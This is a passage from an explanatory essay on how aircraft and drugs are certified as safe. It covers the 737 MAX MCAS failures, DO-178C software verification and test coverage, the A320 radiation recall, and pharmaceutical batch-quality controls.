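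A system failure can also change the loads on an aircraft's structure. Some airliners move their control surfaces automatically to reduce the bending of the wing in a gust, so the wing has to be strong enough to withstand gusts if that system fails. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised section 25.1309, requires applicants to calculate the loads with such a system working and with it failed, and to multiply them by a safety factor that depends on how likely the failure is. The required strength of the wing therefore depends partly on the analysis of its control system.

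Engine tests also depend on analysis, because somebody uses knowledge of how engines break to select the worst case. For the largest engines, the manufacturer fires a bird of about 3.65 kg at 200 knots into the most vulnerable exposed point on the front blades. The engine can be ruined, but it must not catch fire, throw dangerous fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. In the blade-release test, engineers detach the most critical fan blade at maximum permitted speed, and the engine must contain the damage.

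### MCAS and the single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under this system, and two of the aircraft then crashed. Because of its larger engines, the nose tended to rise too easily in some conditions as the angle of attack increased. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

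The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In its review of the MAX after the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its commands as the second.

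The ban on catastrophic single failures applies only to failure conditions that engineers have graded as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had graded an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as major, so the ban did not apply. The permitted rate for a major condition is about one in 100,000 hours, which a single sensor might meet. At that rate, a fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have about 12 such events a year, which is tolerable only if the pilots cope every time.

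The grade also affects how closely a failure condition has to be examined. For catastrophic and hazardous conditions, the FAA normally expects a detailed, usually quantitative analysis. For a major condition in a simpler system, a review of the design and a good service record may be enough. Grading a condition too low can therefore mean that nobody does the analysis that would have exposed the error.

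Boeing's grade for the severity of the failure depended on how it expected pilots to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had used four basic assumptions about crew actions. One, taken from FAA guidance, was that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces. Boeing expected this to take about four seconds. The crews on the accident flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

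The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on pilot error. If a warning is recognisable and the required response isn't too demanding, engineers can assume the pilot will carry it out. In fault-tree terms, the pilot was the second safeguard that had to fail before an MCAS fault became a disaster, but the analysis included no failure rate for the pilot.

### How the design changed and the analysis did not

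Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots rarely make. During flight testing in 2016, pilots found that the nose also rose too easily at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. At low speed a control surface has to move further to have the same effect. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing raised the limit on stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

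The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated the certification documents, including the functional hazard assessment and the system safety assessment, to reflect these changes. Boeing also hadn't adequately reviewed its assumptions or identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload. It reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without adequately checking whether they still applied.

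No single document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Information about it was spread across extensive paperwork, which made it hard for the panel to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The FAA's process starts with a clear statement of what a system does and how it connects to the rest of the aircraft. The later steps depend on that statement, and for MCAS they were done without it.

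Flight tests found a real handling problem that earlier analysis had missed, and they could show that MCAS corrected it when the sensors were working. They gave little information about what would happen when a sensor was wrong. To check the hazard grade, Boeing had pilots in a simulator respond to a stabiliser movement like the one MCAS would command. According to the NTSB, Boeing didn't simulate the false sensor reading that might cause that movement. In a real aircraft, the same bad reading would also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore faced a simpler problem than the airline crews.

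At least one simulator session had pointed to the danger years before the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and judged the result catastrophic. The test could protect passengers only if somebody used it to reconsider the hazard grade, the reliance on a single sensor and the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

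The way regulators treat a changed aircraft is part of the explanation. The MAX was the twelfth variant of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to assess only the changed parts and the areas they affect. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. The process worked for separate changes but didn't adequately deal with their cumulative effects, or with how new systems and pilots would interact across the whole aircraft.

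### Delegation and what the FAA knew

US law lets the FAA delegate some of its certification work to qualified private people. At a large manufacturer, it delegates to a unit of the company's own employees, who examine the designs and make findings on the FAA's behalf. A smaller FAA office supervises the unit. This arrangement makes sense because company engineers know the design best, and most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in some form. The drawback is that these employees are judging their own employer's product.

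The FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals and findings on the MAX to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review didn't think this in itself made the aircraft unsafe, provided the FAA stayed sufficiently involved. But the supervising office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing staff acting for the FAA. It concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and couldn't independently assess the certification work Boeing proposed for MCAS.

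Pilots and the officials responsible for their training also knew little about MCAS. Its description was removed from the draft operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need wasn't fully aware of the function. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also reports that Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. This weakens the argument that it doesn't matter if pilots don't understand a system because someone at the manufacturer always does.

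### Airworthiness directives and later reforms

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft already in service, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order on what operators must inspect, change or stop doing. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive that added a procedure to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. The directive didn't name MCAS or require a design change, so pilots still had to recognise the problem and respond in time. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States.

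A further directive in November 2020 allowed flights to resume once operators had made certain changes. New software compared the two sensors and disabled MCAS if they disagreed by too much. MCAS could activate only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots always kept enough control to overcome it. A safety assessment would normally require measures like these once engineers had graded the hazard as catastrophic.

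Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it could fail. The FAA has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it can't delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour that they rest on. The law also led the FAA, in its 2024 circular, to ask for clearer documentation of technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. Where an analysis relies on the crew, the applicant should verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

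An advisory group had recommended most of the approach in the FAA's new rule, adopted alongside the circular, in 2010, and European regulators adopted much of it before the FAA did. The FAA wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into section 25.1309 itself and tightened the limits on hidden failures. These changes would not have stopped the original version of MCAS if Boeing had still graded the hazard as major. The changes to disclosure and to assumptions about pilots address the MAX's problems more directly.

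### Two readings of the MAX

The crashes can be read as showing how heavily certification depends on understanding the design. Certification includes asking what happens when a sensor gives a false reading, and passengers died because nobody fully traced the consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) support this reading with a wider range of accidents in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check the finished system properly against its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves or the hazard analysis behind them, and describe MCAS as a typical but "egregious" example.

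The other reading is that regulators certify aircraft without understanding them well enough, regardless of the guidance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues this most forcefully. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The committee's majority staff replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months were clear evidence of a "fundamentally flawed" regulatory system. The international panel was more restrained, saying that as systems become more complex, complying with every rule doesn't necessarily make an aircraft safe.

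The two readings are compatible because one is about what the process requires and the other is about how well people carried it out. An applicant must explain how the system can fail, but a certificate can't guarantee that the explanation is correct or that the regulator has understood it. The MAX is strong evidence that a wrong or poorly understood explanation can be fatal, but weaker evidence that such explanations are common. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, although that rate also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control.

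The MAX had completed its certification flight tests, so neither reading supports the view that passing tests is enough. Some of the remedies did involve more testing, and the NTSB called for better flight testing of such systems (Insurance Journal, 2019). A simulator session with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms could well have exposed the danger before the aircraft carried passengers. But to choose that session from the many possible ones, engineers needed to know that MCAS relied on one sensor and that a false reading would set off several other warnings at the same time.

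## Showing that flight software does what was required and nothing else

In both 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS software did what Boeing had specified. Safety engineers decide what flight software has to do and how serious a failure would be. Software engineers then have to show that the finished program meets those requirements and does nothing else that could cause harm.

Applicants usually show this by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. It sets objectives, and the applicant proposes how to meet them. The FAA accepts it as one way to get software approved. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also makes it acceptable in Europe, provided the applicant meets every objective for the software's assurance level and produces all the associated records.

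### From a requirement to a tested program

In an invented example, the system requirement is that an aircraft's spoilers extend automatically on landing. Spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Software engineers turn the system requirement into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do at its boundary with the rest of the system. It might be that the software commands the spoilers to extend if the pilots have armed them and the left or the right main wheels are on the ground. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them, such as which signals to read, how often to read them and what to do if a wheel sensor stops responding.

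Reviewers check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, and the code with the low-level ones. Engineers then test the software with both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a wheel sensor that flickers on and off. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, tests with abnormal inputs may reveal that nobody specified the right response. The developer then has to correct the requirements.

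Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code. Some companies sell tools that analyse a program and generate tests from it. George Romanski, who ran the verification company Verocel, says in an interview with Wong (2014), *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, that this violates the standard because it risks testing what the code does instead of what it is supposed to do. If a programmer had typed "and" for "or" in the spoiler code, a test generated from that code would expect the spoilers to stay down with only one set of wheels on the ground, so the faulty program would pass.

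Engineers also record the links between requirements, code and tests, a practice called traceability. A reviewer can follow the links forward from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and backward from the code to find code that nobody asked for. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

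A high-level requirement may be linked to several low-level ones, and vice versa. Romanski found that the engineers who audit software on the FAA's behalf kept asking Verocel to explain these links, so the company began attaching a written explanation to every link that wasn't obvious and reviewing the explanations as carefully as the requirements.

### More objectives as the stakes rise

The number of objectives depends on the design assurance level, which safety engineers have already set based on the worst effect a failure could have. Some objectives also require independence, meaning someone other than the author must check the work.

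| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At level D, developers have to show that the high-level requirements are sound and that the finished program meets them, but they have no objectives to meet for low-level requirements or source code. According to the FAA guide, DO-178C removed three such objectives that the previous version, DO-178B, had applied at this level. Apart from planning, record-keeping and a few checks on how the program is divided up, the level D process is fairly close to black-box testing. The standard allows it only where a failure would have minor effects at worst. From level C upwards, engineers have to examine the inside of the program.

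*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out what each level adds. Level B has seven more objectives than level C. Three are to check that the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements and the software's architecture suit the computer that will run the program. Three more are to check that engineers can verify the low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code. The seventh is to meet a stricter measure of test coverage. Level A adds only two more objectives, which are to meet a still stricter coverage measure and to check any machine code that the compiler inserted without a matching line of source code.

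The requirement for independent checking increases more steeply. At levels C and D, only quality assurance has to be independent, so developers may check their own technical work. At level B, someone other than the developer must confirm that the high-level and low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and comply with the stage above. Independent checks must also confirm that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code and finished program comply with the low-level requirements, and they must cover the program's data files and the test coverage. Level A requires independence for 12 more objectives.

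### Four tests for three conditions

Structural coverage measures which parts of the code the requirement-based tests have run. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself, a standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

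The spoiler decision has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the pilots have armed the spoilers, B means the left wheels are on the ground, and C means the right wheels are on the ground. These three true-or-false conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: armed | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Should the spoilers extend? |
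|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

Suppose the programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "A and B". Test 1 alone would execute every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together would make the decision come out both true and false. The faulty program would pass both tests but fail test 4, because the spoilers would stay down when only the right wheels had touched the runway.

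A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations but needs only about n + 1 tests for MC/DC. With 20 conditions, that means about 21 tests instead of more than a million. The smaller set can miss errors. If the spoiler code extended the panels only when exactly one set of wheels was down, it would pass all four tests but fail on an ordinary landing with both sets down. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to which tests to write. The FAA tells its engineers to expect tests of all the conditions and their combinations, which for the spoilers means all eight, unless the developer can justify another approach.

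### Code that no test reaches

Engineers use structural coverage mainly to find gaps. If they have tested every requirement and some code has still not run, they have to find out why. If they forgot a test, they add one. If the code does something useful that nobody wrote down, they add the missing requirement and test it. Otherwise they normally remove the code.

Dead code is code that is in the program by mistake and serves no requirement. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that code that looks unreachable may run in circumstances the requirements did not anticipate, and may then do something nobody intended.

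Deactivated code is included on purpose but should not run in the aircraft under review. A manufacturer might use the same program in two models and, in one of them, switch off a function that only the other needs. The developer has to show that the function can't come on by accident or interfere with the rest of the software. According to the FAA, some developers working under DO-178B paid attention only to the mechanism that switches the code off, so DO-178C makes clear that the deactivated code must meet the standard too. Unneeded code can do harm if it runs. The function that failed on the first Ariane 5 rocket had been carried over from Ariane 4, and it was still running after lift-off, when it served no purpose on the new rocket.

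Engineers sometimes add a requirement during design that doesn't come from any higher-level requirement. For instance, they might decide that the spoiler software should ignore any wheel signal shorter than a tenth of a second, so that a flickering sensor can't trigger the spoilers. Confusingly, this is called a derived requirement. The developer has to record the reason for the requirement and send both to the engineers who assess the system's safety. They might see a problem the programmer could not, such as a bouncing landing on which the delay would keep the spoilers down too long.

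Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, MC/DC forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because the tests come from the requirements and must exercise every branch of the code. If the spoiler requirement mentioned only the left wheels and a programmer had added the right ones, no test would vary C to show its effect, and the coverage results would expose the discrepancy. But if the requirement and the code both left out the right wheels, coverage would be complete and the aircraft would still be wrong. No measure of code coverage can reveal that a safeguard is missing if nobody thought to require it, and MCAS had this kind of problem.

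### Reliability figures, exhaustive tests and service history

DO-178C has a section on alternative methods, where an applicant might hope to replace some of this work with evidence from testing or use. One possibility is a statistical model that predicts how reliable the software will be. The committee that wrote the standard gave no guidance on such models because it did not think engineers could rely on the results. This agrees with what Butler and Finelli found in 1993.

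Exhaustive testing is a more promising alternative, and the closest thing in the standard to pure black-box testing. If software is simple and isolated enough for engineers to test every possible input, those tests can replace some of the other verification. But even a function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take almost 585 years to test at a billion per second.

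An applicant can also ask for credit for software that has already worked well in service. DO-178C considerably expanded the conditions for this. According to the FAA, the applicant has to show that the earlier use is relevant to the new aircraft, that there was enough of it, and that any problems were of an acceptable kind. This requires a reliable system for recording and analysing every problem, since software can seem faultless when nobody records its faults. The applicant has to agree the details with the authority in advance, and the safety engineers have to assess how the software was used and what happened. The guide advises FAA engineers to bring in a specialist whenever an applicant proposes using service history.

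Engineers need to know the design to establish that past operation is relevant to a new use, as with the operating-system logs that Ladkin and Littlewood described. Ten million hours of flying the spoiler software on a jet whose wheel sensors never flickered would be little evidence of how it would behave on a new jet with noisier sensors.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In December 2015 the FAA invited government and industry specialists to a workshop on whether a few general properties could express the purpose of its many detailed objectives. They settled on three, called the Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) contains the full text.

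Intent means that the written description of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what the people concerned need, including the requirements of the safety assessment and the regulations. Correctness means that the product does what the description specifies in all foreseeable conditions, normal and abnormal. Innocuity means that anything in the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a developer who needs a few trigonometric functions, installs a whole mathematics library, and then has to show that the unused functions are harmless.

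Together, the properties require all four kinds of design understanding. Judging intent requires knowing the purpose of each function. Engineers need to know the mechanism to show correctness in conditions that no test has reproduced, and the composition, including the parts that nobody asked for, to show innocuity. The accompanying rules also cover process, since developers must define how they will establish the properties, follow that procedure, and record enough about design and manufacture to make consistent copies.

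Holloway explains why process matters by imagining an oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that a product had all three properties, a regulator could approve the product without knowing how it was built or even what the properties meant. In practice, nobody can be certain that a product has them, except perhaps in cases too simple to be useful, and relying on test results alone would mean treating the tests as infallible. Regulators therefore still need insight into how developers did the work.

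The properties are still a proposed alternative route, and Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown they are sufficient. They also depend on the safety assessment being correct, so an error like Boeing's grading of MCAS could go undetected. The group behind them spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Trials showed that the criteria were deficient, and the group decided to ask applicants for an explicit argument instead.

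*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists projects that have since tried the approach. One project used a neural network to monitor the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The engineers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the training data represented the conditions the battery would meet.

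### Understanding or paperwork

All this produces a lot of documentation, and a company could in principle fill in every record without anybody understanding the program. To find out how the records are supposed to show that software is safe, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implied by DO-178C, level by level. For many objectives they could find no stated reason why meeting them should be enough, so they could write only that it was enough, which repeats the conclusion.

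They trace part of the problem to the committee that wrote the standard. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they often disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about why an objective should apply at one level and not another. The lack of recorded reasons may help explain why applicants report that different assessors make different demands. It also makes substitutes for the required methods hard to judge. Rushby gives the example of a company that wants to replace MC/DC with another way of testing thoroughly. If nobody has written down that MC/DC also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes unreachable code, the replacement could lose both benefits without anyone noticing.

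The reconstruction also shows that DO-178C has no objective directly requiring proof that the requirements are complete. The standard relies on a separate safety process to supply sound requirements and the right assurance level. Holloway and Graydon warn that if the requirements are bad, developers who follow the standard may simply implement them correctly.

In *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council found little evidence that following a particular development process makes software dependable. It argued that developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system and support those claims with direct evidence about the system. It wanted them to combine testing with analysis of the design, and to employ people with the expertise to do both. It did not recommend that testing replace the process.

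Nobody has measured how much safer an aircraft becomes when its developer meets 71 objectives instead of 62, so the criticism that the process is paperwork is fair as far as it concerns failure rates. It is less convincing as a description of the work, because nobody can trace a program from requirements to code and back, resolve every coverage gap and answer an auditor's questions about the links without knowing why each piece of code is there. How thorough that knowledge is depends on the company and the auditor, and the 737 MAX showed that supervision can be weak.

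### What the accident record can prove

The best evidence that the system works is its safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to failed verification, and they describe the methods behind this record as quite elementary. Engineers mostly review code, analyse it with software tools and run tests, with very little mathematical proof. This is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. In an earlier paper, Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors.

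The distinction between programming errors and flawed requirements is not always clear. In 2015 the FAA ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch off the aircraft's power periodically, because a counter in the software that controls the generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft could then lose all its alternating current. An engineer could call this a programming error, because the programmer chose a counter that was too small, or a flaw in the requirements, because they did not state how long the software had to run. Errors between two levels of requirements are just as hard to classify. Rushby suspects that many faults arise when engineers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements. An investigator would call the result a flawed requirement, yet DO-178C makes checking that step part of verification.

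Flight software has also failed without causing a crash. In 2005 the software in a Boeing 777 near Perth used data from an accelerometer that had failed years earlier, and the aircraft pitched up sharply. In 2008 an Airbus A330 off Western Australia suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. One of its air-data units had sent brief false spikes in the angle-of-attack data, and the flight-control software failed to filter out one pattern of these spikes. Rushby counts this as an accident because some of the injuries were serious.

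What the record can prove also depends on its length. Suppose the same software had flown for a billion hours without causing a crash. By the formula for a clean test record, that would give 95% confidence in a rate below about one crash in 330 million hours, which is still three times the target for catastrophic failures. Few versions of any flight program will fly that long, because manufacturers keep updating the software.

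Rushby offers a way to relate the record to the work done under the standard. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is harder to achieve than correctness, because it depends on what the requirements should have been and not on what somebody wrote. Perfect software never fails, so in simplified form:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

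Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use testing to limit the chance that it will fail. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development work to limit the chance that software is imperfect. Under that assumption, for level A software to fail less than once in a billion hours, the chance that it is imperfect would have to be about one in a billion.

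Rushby doubts that any development process is that good. The software in the known incidents had flown for far less than a billion hours, so the overall failure rate might be nearer one in ten million, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although they don't claim credit for this under the standard. If that testing limits the second term to one in 1,000, development would need to reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and they count safety failures of any kind, most of which don't destroy an aircraft. But they suggest that DO-178C gets some of the credit for what system testing achieves.

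Other features of the industry may also deserve credit. Investigators study every accident and serious incident, and their findings shape later designs. New airliners closely resemble old ones, and most of the companies that build their systems have long experience. Rushby concluded in 2011 that the approach seems to work rather well, but that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". He worried about manufacturers outsourcing software work to companies without the same safety culture and supervising them less closely.

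On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to take immediate action on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. It had concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls, and it identified one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributor to the incident. European regulators issued an emergency directive the same day. Most of the affected aircraft needed an earlier version of the computer's software reloaded, while some needed different hardware.

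Engineers knew about this hazard long before the recall. They call it a single event upset when a particle of radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory. DO-178C notes that if the system requirements make software responsible for handling these upsets, developers can use techniques that detect and control errors in stored data. In its 2014 guide, the FAA told engineers to make sure that applicants had considered the problem, but accepted that the hardware might deal with it.

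The recall therefore fits Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation if nobody had required the newer software to protect the data, because the requirements were then at fault, as they were with MCAS. It counts against their explanation if the requirement existed and the new version didn't meet it, because verification then failed. Airbus's announcement didn't settle which of these happened. Either way, the A320 family's long service record, which began in 1988, gave no protection against a weakness that came with a later version of the software.

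The standard did help with the response, because at every level from D to A it requires developers to keep old versions of the software retrievable and control which version goes into which aircraft. Airbus could therefore identify the affected aircraft and send airlines an earlier version that didn't have the weakness. By 1 December it reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the change.

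## Showing what a drug is made of and that every batch is the same

Airbus could correct thousands of aircraft within days because every copy of a program is identical to the original. A drug company, by contrast, has to make each batch from fresh raw materials, and a damp ingredient, a worn machine or a new supplier can change the result. Applicants address this risk in the chemistry, manufacturing and controls part of a drug application, where they describe what the product is, how they make it and how they keep each batch the same. This part doesn't have to explain how the drug works in the body.

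### Why a trial result depends on chemistry

A clinical trial records what happened to patients who took tablets from particular batches. Pharmacies later dispense tablets from other batches, and the trial is evidence about those tablets only if they match the tested ones in every way that matters.

Two batches of tablets can contain the right amount of the right molecule and still dissolve at different rates, because the molecules can pack into different crystal forms. In 1998 a previously unknown crystal form of ritonavir, an HIV drug, appeared during production. It was much less soluble, so patients would have absorbed less of the drug. The manufacturer, Abbott, had to stop selling the capsules until it could reformulate them. A routine test of how well the capsules dissolved revealed the problem, but Abbott's chemists had to study the crystals to explain it and work around it.

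Companies also change a drug's formula or manufacturing process between the trials and commercial sale, for instance by moving production to a larger factory. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes guidelines that regulators have agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under EMA's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), an applicant should describe and explain any change to the formula since the main trials and summarise the studies that link the trial version to the commercial one.

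Eli Lilly had trouble with this step when it applied to sell lebrikizumab, an antibody for eczema. The FDA initially refused the application, one of several such refusals described in Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025). There were doubts about whether the commercial product was similar enough to the trial material to give patients the same benefit.

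### What the applicant has to describe

The US requirements are in *Content and format of an NDA*, a section of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations. Each technical section of an NDA, or new drug application, must contain enough detail for the FDA to make "a knowledgeable judgment" about approval.

A company that wants to sell a new blood-pressure tablet must fully describe the active ingredient, including its physical and chemical properties and how the company synthesises and purifies it. It must list everything it uses to make the tablet, even a solvent that evaporates before the end. It must also describe the equipment and production steps for a commercial batch, and supply the production records for the batches it used in its main stability studies and in studies of how much drug reaches the blood.

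The company also has to explain why the other ingredients are there. A tablet might contain a filler to make it big enough to handle, starch to make it break up in the stomach and a lubricant to stop it sticking to the press. Under EMA's Q8 guideline, the applicant should relate the amount and properties of each ingredient to its function, and show that the ingredient will still work at the end of the tablet's shelf life. The applicant has to give a reason even for a groove for snapping the tablet in half.

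The company then proposes specifications, which are lists of tests with a method and an acceptable result for each. For example, each tablet might have to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated 50 milligrams, and 80% of the stated amount might have to dissolve within 30 minutes. Under another guideline, ICH Q6A, specifications are meant to confirm a product's quality, while the company fully characterises the product during development. The FDA can ask for samples to repeat the tests and check the company's methods in its own laboratories.

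To test for impurities, chemists need some idea of which ones to expect. Under EMA's *ICH guideline Q11 on development and manufacture of drug substances* (2012), they should understand how impurities form, whether later reactions turn them into something else, and whether purification removes them. A washing step may remove a by-product that dissolves in water, for example. But if the by-product reacts in the next step instead, a test for it could be negative while the new compound it formed remained in the tablet.

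To set an expiry date, the company stores samples and measures how they change. Aspirin slowly reacts with moisture to form salicylic acid and acetic acid, which is why an old bottle can smell of vinegar. Storing the tablets at a higher temperature lets the company see the change sooner, but chemists have to know that the heat is speeding up the same reaction that would happen on the shelf.

During production, staff monitor the conditions that affect the result, such as how much moisture remains in the powder before they press it into tablets. The company also has to validate the process by showing that it can reliably make a product that meets the specifications when run at full scale on the intended equipment.

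### What a sample of 20 can show

Testing the finished tablets would catch some mistakes without most of this work. If a factory has put the wrong ingredient into a whole batch, testing one tablet will reveal it.

Faults that affect only some of the tablets are much harder to find. Suppose 1% of the tablets in a batch of a million contain too little of the drug. If an inspector takes 20 tablets at random, the chance that all 20 are good is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The inspector would need 299 tablets for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If only one tablet in 10,000 were faulty, the inspector would need about 30,000 for the same chance. Chemists usually have to dissolve a tablet to measure what is in it, so a company can't test every tablet it sells this way.

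These figures also assume a random sample. If a machine went wrong in the last ten minutes of a run and the inspector took all the tablets from the first hour, testing even 299 of them would not reveal the fault. Someone who knows how the machine fails can choose a better time to take the sample.

Testing can fall far short of showing that a batch of injections is sterile. For a large batch, the standard sterility test uses 20 containers. If one container in 1,000 were contaminated, the batch would pass 98% of the time. For injections sterilised in their final containers, the usual target is no more than one contaminated container in a million. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would mean testing about three million containers and finding none contaminated.

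Manufacturers can reach the target by calculation instead. If each minute at 121°C kills 90% of the toughest microbes likely to be present, and a vial starts with no more than 100 of them, then an average of at most one microbe per vial survives after two minutes, and at most one per million vials after eight. Nobody could confirm that figure by opening vials, so the manufacturer relies on knowing how quickly heat kills the microbes, how many there were at the start and whether every vial reached the right temperature.

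### What "quality cannot be tested into products" means

EMA's Q8 guideline includes the common industry saying that "quality cannot be tested into products" and adds that quality "should be built in by design". The guideline defines quality as a drug's suitability for its intended use, including its identity, strength and purity. The principle is therefore mainly about making the product properly, and regulators still rely on efficacy trials to find out whether the drug works.

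The principle also allows final tests, which a company can include in its control strategy, the set of checks that keeps production working as intended. These tests can stop a bad batch from leaving the factory, but they can't repair it and may not show what went wrong.

The guideline also describes a more ambitious approach called quality by design. The company works out how its materials and machine settings affect the important properties of the product. It may then propose a design space, the combinations of materials and settings it has shown to give good results. Once regulators approve the design space, the company can adjust production within it without asking them again.

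A design space has to account for combinations of settings, not only a separate safe range for each one. Suppose tablets dissolve well when the company presses medium-sized particles hard or coarse particles gently. They might still dissolve too slowly if it presses coarse particles hard, even though each setting was acceptable in the earlier tests. To discover this problem, chemists have to understand how the settings interact or test the combination.

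A company that understands its process well may be able to do less final testing. For example, weighing tablets during production and scanning them with near-infrared light to measure the drug inside can give better assurance than testing a small sample at the end. According to the guideline, regulators should judge an application on "the level of knowledge gained, and not the volume of data".

However, quality by design is optional. Under EMA's Q11 guideline, a company can take a traditional approach, in which it fixes the operating ranges, shows that the process is reproducible and tests the result against set limits. The company still has to identify the properties that matter, choose a suitable process and decide how to control it. But if it knows that a reaction works at 60°C and keeps to that temperature, regulators can accept that it can't explain why 70°C would spoil the reaction.

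### Heparin and the test that measured only its effect

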